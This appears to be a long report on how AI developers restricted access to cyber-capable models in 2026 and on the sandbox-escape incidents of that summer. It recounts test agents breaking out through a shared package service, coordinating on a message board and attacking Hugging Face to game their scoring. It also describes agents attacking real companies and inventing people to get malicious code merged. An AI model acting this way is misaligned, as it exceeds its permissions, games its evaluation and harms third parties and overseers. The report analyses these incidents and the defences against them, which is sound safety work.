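An isolated network can protect a model from theft, but not from customers who misuse it through the API. In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to sell its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the general public because it judged the model too good at breaking into computers. It gave access only to selected organisations, so they could find and fix flaws in important software.

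Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced the programme on April 7, reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in the operating system OpenBSD was 27 years old. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. The model found nearly all of these flaws without human guidance and worked out how to exploit many of them.

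Anthropic expected other models to reach this level soon and wanted to give defenders a head start. Eleven partners joined at launch, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software got access. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use. In June it added about 150 organisations, including suppliers of power, water and health care. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also got access.

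### Why the user matters as much as the request

A filter on requests can't easily separate defenders from attackers, because both ask for the same things. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a program that exploits a published flaw in React, a popular set of web-programming tools. A company might use the program to check that its fix works, while a criminal might use it to attack companies that haven't fixed the flaw.

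GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards refused to write the program. The same model wrote it for a user OpenAI had vetted, but wouldn't run it against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive version for a smaller group of defenders, would do both.

OpenAI had started this programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. A week after the Glasswing announcement, it said it would expand the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that Anthropic was admitting only about 40 organisations at the time. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argued that it was neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and proposed clear criteria and automated identity checks instead.

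OpenAI's approach helps small defenders who have no contacts at an AI company. But an identity check doesn't show what someone intends to do, and a programme with thousands of members gives an impostor more chances to get in.

In August OpenAI divided access into two tiers, Daybreak Blue for most defensive work and Daybreak Red for authorised attacks on a company's own or a client's systems. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) reports how often OpenAI's models completed requests for advanced attack techniques. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, completed 1.5% of them with standard safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which requires Red access, completed 95.0%.

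These figures mostly measure the models' willingness to comply with requests, not their skill. In another test of how well the models found and reported flaws, GPT-5.6-Cyber scored slightly lower than Sol, which OpenAI attributes to GPT-5.6-Cyber's shorter reports. By restricting access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, OpenAI is therefore largely withholding this greater willingness from the public.

### One model as two products

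In June 2026, Anthropic released the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5, which anyone could use, and Claude Mythos 5, which was limited to vetted organisations. Anthropic put classifiers in front of Fable that redirect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and notify the user. Fewer than 5% of sessions were redirected this way. For Mythos 5, Anthropic lifted the cybersecurity safeguards.

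Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November, follow the same plan. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes Mythos as available to vetted security teams and life scientists. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Mythos scored 75.3% and Fable, the public model, scored 74.6%, so most customers lose little by using Fable. Anthropic attributes the gap to Fable's safeguards.

Only the software around the model separates the public product from the restricted one, which is a weakness of this design. A thief who stole Fable's weights would also have Mythos. A customer with a reliable jailbreak for Fable could get restricted help without vetting. Before the June release, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, one that works on nearly any request, and found none. But the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test.

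### From application to withdrawal

A penetration-testing firm, which companies pay to attack their systems and report the weaknesses, must pass several checks to get Mythos with reduced safeguards. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers since October 2026, and such a firm would usually apply for the middle one, Red Team Access.

Anthropic checks the firm's legal name, address and registration number, and the identity of the person applying. It also wants evidence that the firm does this work, such as an industry accreditation or public credit for finding a flaw. A small firm without either can offer a registration at least a year old, two certified testers, public information about its services and a recent report or client reference. Anthropic prefers evidence it can look up in a public register to screenshots or LinkedIn profiles.

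Approval alone doesn't turn on access. If the firm uses the API, an administrator has to put the approved testers in a separate workspace (a part of the account with its own members and settings) and turn on the permission there. The tier allows at most 75 users, including all administrators. If the firm goes over the limit, all its workspaces lose access until it removes someone. The limit gives the firm a reason to delete forgotten accounts, which Anthropic couldn't easily find.

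The firm must also turn off API keys for that workspace, so a thief has no long-lived key to copy. Its programs can instead log in with short-lived tokens tied to their identity in the firm's own cloud. The lowest tier, Defense Access, still allows keys that last up to seven days, but Anthropic will ban those too from December 15.

OpenAI sets permissions separately for each model. Under its rules as of late November, Blue access reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol but not on the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, which requires Red. GPT-6 Cyber requires another approval on top of Red and accepts API requests only from network addresses on an allowlist. In OpenAI's programming app, the user also has to turn on the reduced safeguards.

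| Rule | Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | OpenAI's Daybreak |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | Defense Access only | Blue only, with a few exceptions |
| Offensive testing | Red Team Access, or Specialized Access (at most 25 users) for systems such as power grids | Red, for organisations only |
| Strongest cyber model | Mythos in every tier, with different safeguards | GPT-6 Cyber, with separate approval |
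| Use for customers | Separate approval for each service or product | Only through a partner programme |
| Storage of prompts | Required, with some exemptions | Approval does not include zero data retention |

Limits on sharing access with others affect the testing firm more than most applicants, because nearly all its work is for clients. Its first approval covers only its own systems. To work for clients, it has to register a managed service, in which its staff operate the model and give the client only finished work they have reviewed. Anthropic doesn't yet approve products that let customers write their own prompts. OpenAI bans members from reselling or forwarding access. Under OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026), partners such as Accenture and Cloudflare can use the models for customers, but access stays with the partner.

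Anthropic normally stores Mythos requests and answers for 30 days so that it can investigate attacks spread over many requests. It logs each time an employee reads them. Some organisations are exempt from this storage, which protects their confidential work but leaves Anthropic with less evidence if one of their employees misuses the model.

Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Members can also lose access through no fault of their own. In August OpenAI removed some individuals from Daybreak Blue because of an error in its verification process and told them to apply again. It didn't allow appeals against failed checks. After the June launch, Anthropic suspended both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Techzine reported that Anthropic had received a directive from Washington to block access. Anthropic later restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations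 with the government's approval. Defenders who rely on a restricted model therefore need another way to work if they suddenly lose access.

### Unauthorised use of Mythos Preview

Most of these detailed rules came after a report of unauthorized access to the first restricted release. On April 21, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it and had used it regularly since. Bloomberg relied on an anonymous source and documentation. *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (Jungco, 2026) adds that the group provided screenshots and a live demonstration.

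Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It said it had found no evidence that the activity went beyond that environment or affected its own systems.

The remaining details come from Bloomberg's source, whose account Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* quotes at length. The source had permission to use some Anthropic models and testing software through contract work evaluating them. A breach at the training-data company Mercor had revealed the format Anthropic had used for other models, and the group used that format to guess where Mythos was located online. The source said the group could also use other unreleased Anthropic models.

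According to the source, the group avoided cybersecurity prompts and built simple websites so that Anthropic wouldn't notice. The demonstration is fairly good evidence that the group had access, but much weaker evidence that its use was harmless, which only someone with the logs could check.

In late April, VKTR reported that Anthropic had not confirmed how the group got in, whether the company had cut off their access, or whether they had used the model's offensive abilities. No public account of the investigation's outcome has appeared since.

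### Why a hidden address isn't enough

If the source's account is right, the contractor's permission was too broad and the unadvertised address added little protection. Developers' model names tend to follow a pattern, so someone who knows the old names has few candidates to try for a new one. If 10,000 names fit the pattern, a program that tries one per second can try them all in under three hours.

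A long random address would be almost impossible to guess, but, as with Microsoft's storage link, anyone with a copy could use it and the developer couldn't cancel it for just one person.

It is better for the API to check an account's permissions as usual, with a separate permission for each restricted model. A contractor approved to evaluate one model then can't reach another, even if it knows that model's address. The API can still leave restricted models off its public list. For example, OpenAI's list may omit GPT-5.5-Cyber, but an organisation also needs approval before it can use the model.

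One Slashdot commenter guessed that Anthropic had given one group of testers access to all its preview models. That would explain how the forum members reached several unreleased models, but Anthropic hasn't confirmed it. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* blamed reliance on vendor environments instead of technical controls. That is plausible but hard to judge without knowing what controls the vendor had.

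Filters for dangerous requests were unlikely to flag people building simple websites. A daily check of the accounts using Mythos against the list of approved users might have exposed the group within a day. According to the source, the group had been using the model for about two weeks before Bloomberg's report.

### Mercor and what contractors keep

Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers, writers and other experts to help produce training data for AI companies. It confirmed that it was one of thousands of companies affected by the poisoned versions of LiteLLM, which collected credentials from the machines that installed them (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*).

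An extortion group called Lapsus$ then claimed to have up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code and database records. It published samples that appeared to contain internal messages and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Mercor did not answer Fortune's questions about the claims, and The Record reported a claim of only hundreds of gigabytes, so the size of the theft remains uncertain.

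Meta suspended its work with Mercor, and OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). The breach could expose training methods as well as personal data, because people who write training examples need instructions and scoring rules that show what the developer wants the model to learn. Mercor worked for all three competitors, so a single break-in could expose secrets from each.

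The breach also exposed workers' data. OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026) counted at least seven class actions by late April over the exposed information, which included biometrics and screenshots of contractors' computers. Such screenshots can also create a security problem for the developer, because they may show confidential instructions or anything else a contractor had open.

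When a task ends, the developer can close the contractor's account, but the contractor still remembers the project, and the contracting firm may still have files, messages and passwords. The developer may not know when somebody leaves the contracting firm, so an account can stay open long after the work ends. Bloomberg's source appears to have used both leftover information and leftover access, with naming details from Mercor and permissions from evaluation work for a company that Bloomberg did not name.

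A developer can limit this by giving each contractor a personal account that covers one task and expires on a set date, even if the contracting firm forgets to report a departure. It can also have contractors work on machines it controls, so that fewer files end up elsewhere. Knowledge is harder to take back, so a developer should assume that outsiders will eventually learn its model names and internal addresses, and make sure that knowing them isn't enough to get in. Contractors can also cause harm by mistake. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) traced four break-ins by its models to test environments from a single evaluation partner.

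### What the head start was worth

Early results support giving defenders access first. By April 21, Mozilla had used Mythos Preview to find and repair 271 flaws in its Firefox browser, according to *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). If Anthropic had released the model to everyone on April 7, attackers could have searched for the same flaws while Mozilla was still repairing them.

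Mythos' lead over other developers' models was short. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) reported on May 7 that GPT-5.5, released about two weeks earlier, was nearly as good as Mythos at finding and exploiting flaws. But GPT-5.5 had safeguards against misuse, so its release didn't necessarily end the defenders' advantage. That advantage ends when attackers get a similar model that will help them, and outsiders can't reliably tell when that happens.

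Defenders also need time to install patches. A one-month head start is too short if a model finds a flaw on day 1, the software's developers finish the patch on day 20, and most users install it by day 50. A hospital that updates its machines only once a year, in January, gains little from a patch released in April.

### Who decides, and who gets left out

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations lobbied Anthropic for two months to get Mythos Preview. A security company with access may be able to build products that its competitors can't match, so the developer's choice of customers affects who succeeds in another industry. The developer also earns money from the customers it admits. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called Anthropic's promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing", although OpenAI restricts its own cyber models in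 much the same way.

Favouritism is harder when access depends on published criteria, such as those in Anthropic's October rules, than when applicants lobby for it privately. But Anthropic still judges the applications, and the US government helps review those for the highest tier. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually be the best home for large cybersecurity projects like Glasswing. Such a body could also decide who gets access, though it would need enough technical knowledge to do so quickly.

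Delays matter because an organisation may not discover that it needs a restricted model until it is under attack. The security specialist Alex Goller said in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* that Hugging Face's staff couldn't use the leading models while responding to the July break-in. Goller thought Daybreak Blue would fix this, but it can do so mainly for organisations that apply in advance. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days, which is a long time during an attack. Its Red Team reviews were taking more than two weeks because of high demand.

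Admitting more defenders makes the restriction harder to enforce, just as each new recipient made a leak of LLaMA more likely. David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, told Fortune that thousands of people at the first 40 or so companies probably had access to Mythos, and that this made a leak nearly inevitable. He also concluded that China must already have broken in, but offered no evidence beyond the forum group's success.

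A leak of API access does less lasting damage than a leak of weights, because the developer can cut off the intruder. But someone who used Mythos for a day to find a flaw in a bank's software would still know about the flaw after losing access.

Since August, Anthropic has tried to help more defenders without giving them the model. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes products that run Mythos in the background and return only a specific result, such as a suggested fix. Customers can't tell the model to write an attack, so Anthropic has less need to vet each one.

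A suggested repair still reveals where the flaw is, which would help an attacker who submitted somebody else's code. Anthropic intends its own scanning product for code that belongs to the customer, but the announcement doesn't explain how Anthropic checks ownership. Companies that build such products also need access to Mythos, so an intruder could still try to reach the model through one of them.

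## Summer 2026: Test environments that failed to contain models

Vetting customers doesn't prevent a model from attacking other companies while its developer is testing it. In July 2026, several models that OpenAI was testing for their ability to exploit software flaws escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face and parts of OpenAI's own research systems. Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Meta and Google also had models that attacked real systems or people during tests.

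OpenAI's incident, over which California sued the company in November, was largely a failure of separation. Tens of thousands of test runs were supposed to be isolated from each other and from the internet, but they shared a service that was connected to the internet.

### The service that every sandbox could reach

OpenAI trains and tests many of its models as agents, which work on a task by running commands on a computer. According to OpenAI's August technical report on the incident, each run had its own container. Some runs could browse the web through a controlled cache, while others were meant to have no internet access.

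Programming tasks often need extra software packages, so OpenAI ran a copy of Artifactory, a package service made by JFrog, inside its research network. When an agent asked for a package, Artifactory could download it from the internet, keep a copy and pass it on. OpenAI did this to stop the containers from contacting public registries directly and to make the research run more reliably.

Artifactory therefore had the internet connection that the sandboxes lacked, and OpenAI had given the agents a shared login to it. At OpenAI's invitation, two researchers from the evaluation organisation METR and one from the safety group Redwood Research studied how the agents behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) notes that Artifactory doesn't separate its users' activity, so agents could see what others were downloading.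 The agents got out by exploiting previously unknown flaws in Artifactory to make it send requests to the internet for them.

The models were taking a test called ExploitGym, which has 898 tasks. In each, a model must exploit a particular flaw in a program and bring back a piece of text, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block such work to measure the models' full ability. Most of the attack came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent and never planned to release. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

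### From the first notes to the alert

The first signs came during training, two months before the break-in at Hugging Face.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| May 8–13 | One agent, given a task it couldn't complete offline, tried to reach the internet through Artifactory. Others left notes there asking for missing files, and the notes grew into a message board | No known response |
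| May 26 | Reached the internet through Artifactory | Around this time, an internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| June 26–27 | Took administrator control of Artifactory | A monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, but on-call staff advised that the test didn't have to stop |
| July 4–7 | Overloaded Artifactory until it failed | Found the break-in, rebuilt Artifactory, removed the shared login and restarted the cybersecurity tests |
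| July 8–10 | Got out through another flaw, set up a new message board and found exposed Hugging Face credentials | Didn't recognise the escape |
| July 11–13 | Broke into Hugging Face | Didn't recognise the attack |
| July 19 | Took control of an OpenAI research cluster | An alert led responders to stop ExploitGym |

OpenAI later found that agents first wrote a file to Artifactory on April 20, but the earliest known message to other agents dates from May 12.

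At Hugging Face, the agents ran commands on 41 production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from one machine to administrator-level access on several clusters in under 13 hours. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data.

Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a worried customer. On July 20, OpenAI's investigators asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials they had found, and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced them because of the attack. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, says this was when OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same incident.

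Wijk and colleagues counted about 1,200 agents on the July message board, of which about 700 joined the attack. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks, but they believed the scoring program would also check their method. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked so that they could trick the program. OpenAI's version of the program didn't check the method, so the attack didn't help them.

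### Open connections at Anthropic and AISI

OpenAI's disclosure on July 21 led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude broke into real organisations' systems. Four of the six involved the same organisation, so Anthropic counted three incidents. By September it had found a fourth incident.

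The three incidents involved test environments from Irregular, an evaluation partner. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the machines online. In the most serious case, the invented company that Claude was supposed to attack had the same name as a real website. When Claude had trouble reaching the invented target, it attacked the real company and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data.

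In another case Claude published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems ran before the registry removed it about an hour later. In the third, a newer model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped once it concluded that the company was real. The earliest of these incidents happened in April. Neither of the first two organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed anything.

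AISI connected its test to the internet on purpose, so that agents could download tools and work under the same conditions as a human attacker (*Incident Report*, 2026). It ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations.

Nine of those 10 runs used Anthropic's Mythos 5, which misbehaved in about a fifth of its 43 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and invented several people to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

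| Case | Internet access | Main fault | How the developer or tester found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | None directly, but a shared service had it | The service could carry requests out | An alert about its own systems, eight days after the break-in at Hugging Face began |
| Anthropic | Open by mistake | Nobody checked that the environment was offline | A review of old records, up to three months later |
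| AISI | Open on purpose | Few limits on what agents could do with it | An alert about unusual traffic, three days after the behaviour began |

Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that Meta had disclosed similar behaviour in internal tests. In September, The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had broken into three companies. Google confirmed that the model had entered real companies' systems during testing.

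Anthropic's and OpenAI's cases need different fixes. A correct network setting would have prevented Anthropic's incidents at Irregular. OpenAI had already blocked direct access, so it needed protection that would work even when a trusted service had an unknown flaw. In July, Anthropic considered its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the model's values. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published a month later, also attributes them to the models' willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task.

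### What the runs passed on to one another

Separate containers give little protection if they can all write to the same place. Both training and evaluation runs could use Artifactory, so an agent that failed its task could still leave a password or a working technique there for the next agent. On July 19, agents using a different research model found key material that earlier agents had left in Artifactory's storage and used it to regain administrator access.

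OpenAI's rebuild in early July cleared the message board but didn't change the models. The research model behind most of the attack had trained while the earlier board and internet access were available. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs that contributed to that model and found that agents increasingly probed the machines around them and shared data through improvised channels during the run, and that training sometimes rewarded them for probing.

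thezvi, in *What Happened*, criticised OpenAI for repairing a single flaw while it continued to train the affected models. OpenAI's findings support much of this criticism. If a training environment leaks, the company needs to examine the checkpoints that came out of it as well as the machines. It may have to go back to an earlier one. Anthropic did this in February 2026 for a different reason, when it threw away three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model had started to game its rewards.

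Training and evaluation also need separate supporting services. If they share a package service, a habit the model learned in training or a file left over from it can spoil a test, and an attack during a test can damage training. Separate copies cost more to run and patch, but an intruder in one would have to find another way into the other.

### Weaker protection in testing than in production

Developers test models without some of their usual safeguards because a filter that blocks every attack would hide what the model can do. As a result, the least predictable models run with the least protection. OWASP described a similar reversal for data, where the development environment is riskier than production.

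Some of the missing safeguards would not have spoiled the measurement. For example, a monitor that only watches for escapes leaves an agent free to attack its assigned target. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the company already used such monitors, which read a model's reasoning trace, on much of its other work but not on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The monitors may perform less well in future incidents, because OpenAI improved its detection methods with this one in mind.

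OpenAI also found that the models attacked infrastructure over 100 times less often when it gave them ChatGPT's standing instructions and surrounding software. Tests run on a large scale, so some attacks could still occur. If models had attacked infrastructure in 3% of runs before, a hundredfold drop would leave attacks in three of every 10,000 runs.

The design of the tasks made matters worse. Before the incident, 198 of the ExploitGym tasks (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some may be impossible. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. AISI found a similar problem in some of its runs, where a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't succeed within the rules. Agents also misbehaved in runs with correct instructions, so impossible tasks explain only part of the behaviour.

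### Warnings that went nowhere

OpenAI had at least three chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face. An internal team saw forbidden internet access in late May. On June 27, responders knew that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route into the network, yet the test continued. On July 5, responders found that somebody had taken over Artifactory. But the leaders handling the problem didn't know about the message board or understand its importance, and they treated a group of cooperating agents as a fault in one program.

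The detector worked on June 27, but people decided to carry on, so a better detector would not have been enough. OpenAI acknowledges that the early signals should have led to a faster response.

The delay on July 19 was shorter, but responders still took more than five hours to begin stopping the test runs. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and they began at 17:37. In between, at 14:43, agents stole credentials that let them read 956 stored secrets, including some belonging to OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

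### Whether the package service was necessary

Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of LangGuard AI, told The Stack that agents did not need a live package service because they could ask a person, or another agent outside the sandbox, to fetch a package and put it in a read-only folder. He also said that high-security tests often use a data diode, a device that physically lets data travel in only one direction.

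A read-only folder would have closed the two most important routes, because agents couldn't have left notes in it and it would have had no program that could contact the internet for them. The drawback is the wait for each new package. Training covers so many kinds of tasks that staff can't easily predict what an agent will need. Keirstead's criticism is much stronger for a fixed test such as ExploitGym, where staff can prepare most packages in advance.

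OpenAI says that some work needed packages or web access, and that its rules balanced security against usefulness based on how it understood the threat at the time. When OpenAI (2026) first disclosed the incident, it called the environment "highly isolated". It later said it had tested and validated the sandbox, but has not described those tests in detail.

On July 1, the OpenAI engineer Abhishek Bhardwaj gave a public talk about stopping agents that try to take over their own machines. Bhardwaj preferred microVMs, small virtual machines that each have their own kernel, to ordinary containers and gVisor. On July 20, OpenAI made microVMs compulsory for all work in the affected research environment. But even a perfect microVM would have let an agent send requests to Artifactory, because OpenAI had deliberately allowed them. A test of the sandbox therefore has to include every service the sandbox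 can reach.

### Closing the ways out

In August, OpenAI and Anthropic described similar fixes. Anthropic had made many of its fixes before the July incidents, in a company-wide effort that started in early April. That effort overlooked evaluations, especially those run by partners.

If an agent in a rebuilt environment finds a new flaw in a supporting service and takes control of it, the first obstacle it faces is the network restrictions. Anthropic set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default, and OpenAI is restricting its research clusters to a tight allowlist. OpenAI's riskiest jobs are not allowed to reach the internet, even indirectly through another service, except for a controlled cache when a particular task needs it.

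An agent that takes over one service also shouldn't gain access to the others. Anthropic now requires internal services to verify each other's identity before they communicate. In a common version, each service presents its own certificate with every connection. A password store can then accept requests from the training program and refuse them from the package service, even though both are inside the network. The check doesn't help if the agent has taken over a service whose requests the store accepts, so each service also needs narrow permissions.

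An agent has less to steal when fewer accounts have standing access. Anthropic reduced the number of people and programs that always have access to systems holding weights or customer data, and retired some shared services. OpenAI also cut standing privileges and removed Artifactory from the research environment where the incident began.

The agent might instead attack the machine that runs its sandbox. Both companies have moved high-risk work to stronger isolation, for which OpenAI uses virtual machines. On July 19, agents created new connections that could have exposed some of OpenAI's internal systems to the internet. OpenAI has since added two sets of network rules, one around the sandbox and one around the whole cluster, and extra controls meant to stop a compromised program from changing those rules.

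Anthropic asks its testing partners to keep API keys outside the sandbox. The agent can connect only to the model's API, and a proxy outside the sandbox can add the key to each request so that the agent never holds it.

### Why the layers have to be independent

Anthropic concluded that its tests had relied largely on one layer, the configuration of the environment. Suppose one run in 1,000 gets past a single layer. In a test with 20,000 runs, about 20 will get through. Adding a second layer that is equally strong and fails independently reduces the expected number to 0.02, because only one run in a million gets past both.

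The benefit of having two barriers disappears if both depend on the same thing. A firewall that trusts the package service adds little once an agent controls that service. The benefit also shrinks if agents can communicate, because an agent that gets past the first barrier can tell the others how, and all of them can then work on the second. Blocking messages between runs therefore strengthens every other layer.

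The weight enclaves proposed in the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* apply the same idea with a limit built into hardware. OpenAI's new controls are mostly software, so they are cheaper and easier to adjust, but an agent might find flaws in them too.

### Checks before and during each run

Anthropic now asks partners to verify before every evaluation that the sandbox is offline. They first check the configuration, then ask the model to try to escape, under close supervision and with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. This test runs without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox.

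A wrong setting is fairly easy to find this way. A single attempt to open an outside web page would probably have shown that Irregular's machines were online. Unknown flaws are much harder to rule out. If a model fails to escape in n independent rehearsals, the usual 95% upper limit on its chance of escaping in one run is about

3 / n

After 300 failed attempts, the chance of escape could still be as high as 1% per attempt, which would mean about 100 escapes in a test with 10,000 runs. To reduce that to one escape, a partner would need about 30,000 failed attempts. Anthropic recommends testing at length for this reason, but few partners could run that many attempts, so they also need the other layers.

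Partners must also confirm that each task has a solution and state in the prompt what is off limits. Anthropic wants them to write "You should not access the internet" instead of telling the model that it has no access. If the connection turns out to be open, the instruction still applies, whereas a claim that the model has no access would be false and may lead it to treat real systems as part of a simulation.

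A new classifier at Anthropic monitors runs for escape attempts and unexpected internet access. When it finds either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI's system starts with fast detectors that inspect the model's internal activity and passes suspicious cases to slower, more thorough ones. It is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false, they are expected to pause the work. If a similar rule had applied to the alert at 12:03 on July 19, responders would have stopped the agents about two hours before the credential theft.

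OpenAI is also building tools that use its own models to regularly attack its research environments. A sandbox that passed earlier tests may later develop a gap because somebody changed an unrelated setting. But a model can find only the flaws within its ability, so the developer has to repeat the tests whenever a stronger model arrives.

AISI will now require a specific reason for giving agents internet access, and it is adding finer network controls and live monitoring to its cybersecurity tests. Agents could still download approved tools, which keeps the tests somewhat realistic. But the restrictions may make the results less informative about what a criminal with an unrestricted connection could do.

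### What the repairs cost

OpenAI stopped all use of the research model behind the attack and of models derived from it. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold on August 26. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller runs and work on customer products continued.

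The incident was one reason for the pause. Another was early evidence that OpenAI's upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity ability in the company's safety policy, so some of the disruption would probably have happened anyway. The new monitoring will continue to require additional computing power, equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored work uses.

OpenAI moved staff to security, safety and alignment work but did not say how many. Anthropic redirected about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy during its spring effort, and its product teams paused most new features. By early summer, most of the teams had met the conditions for returning to their usual work.

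After the July incidents, Anthropic briefly stopped its internal cybersecurity tests and paused those run by partners until new rules were in place. It also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, and some were still awaiting manual review at the end of August. These pauses also delayed safety work, because developers use the tests to decide which safeguards a model needs.

### How adequate the repairs are

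The investigation by Wijk and colleagues covered mainly July 7 to July 13, and OpenAI's planned changes were outside its scope. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, concluded that the old monitoring had been inadequate and noted that OpenAI had not published the prompt it gave the agents. Without the prompt, outsiders can't tell whether clearer limits would have made a difference.

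thezvi credited OpenAI with taking costly precautions but argued that the company still didn't understand what had gone wrong or what it needed to fix. That goes too far as a description of OpenAI's August report, which covers shared services, training, monitoring and escalation. It is a fairer warning about the next incident, since OpenAI built many of its repairs around this one.

Anthropic scanned its recent internal tests and found no case in which a model had broken through the sandbox to reach forbidden outside systems. It did find several misconfigurations that models had used. None led to a break-in elsewhere, but Anthropic was still correcting them at the end of August.

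Anthropic found that its human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms. OpenAI's 30-minute rule could fail in the same way, because staff who receive many false alarms may dismiss a real one. OpenAI is working on a system that would stop a test automatically if nobody answers an alert, but this wouldn't help when somebody answers and makes the wrong decision, as happened on June 27.

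## 2023 to December 2026: From guidance to legal duties

No US law specified how OpenAI had to isolate the test environment that its agents escaped from in July 2026. Governments had been publishing advice on access control and environment separation since 2023, and some had made parts of it legally binding. But most of the resulting duties concern the theft of weights, and few specify how well a company must protect them.

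### Advice that nobody has to follow

In July 2023, leading AI companies promised the White House that they would protect their unreleased weights. That October, President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) required developers of the most powerful models to report to the government how they protected their weights. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

CISA and NCSC's *US-UK Guidelines for secure AI system development* came out in November 2023 with the support of agencies from more than a dozen other countries. The guidelines recommend that developers control access to their models, data, APIs and training pipelines, in research as well as in live services, and separate the environments that hold sensitive code or data. They also recommend monitoring users' queries for attempts to extract confidential information. They set no numerical limits on access,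 so a company could let 50 or 5,000 people read its weights and still believe it was following them.

In *CISA, UK NCSC, and 17 Other Countries Issue Landmark Joint Guidelines* (2023), the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine explains that the guidelines aren't binding but advises developers to compare their own practices with them. Many state and federal laws require "reasonable" or "appropriate" security, and a court deciding what was reasonable may give some weight to official advice.

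NSA's *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), written with CISA, the FBI and agencies from four allied countries, is much more specific. Under this guidance, a defence contractor that wants to run another company's model on its own servers should first inspect the model in a secure development zone, then run it in a hardened container or virtual machine, behind a firewall with an allowlist. It should encrypt the weights, keep the key in a separate hardware device, and store the weights in a separate vault or enclave. The API should require a login, check permissions and return no more data than the task needs. Outside experts should try to break into the system before launch.

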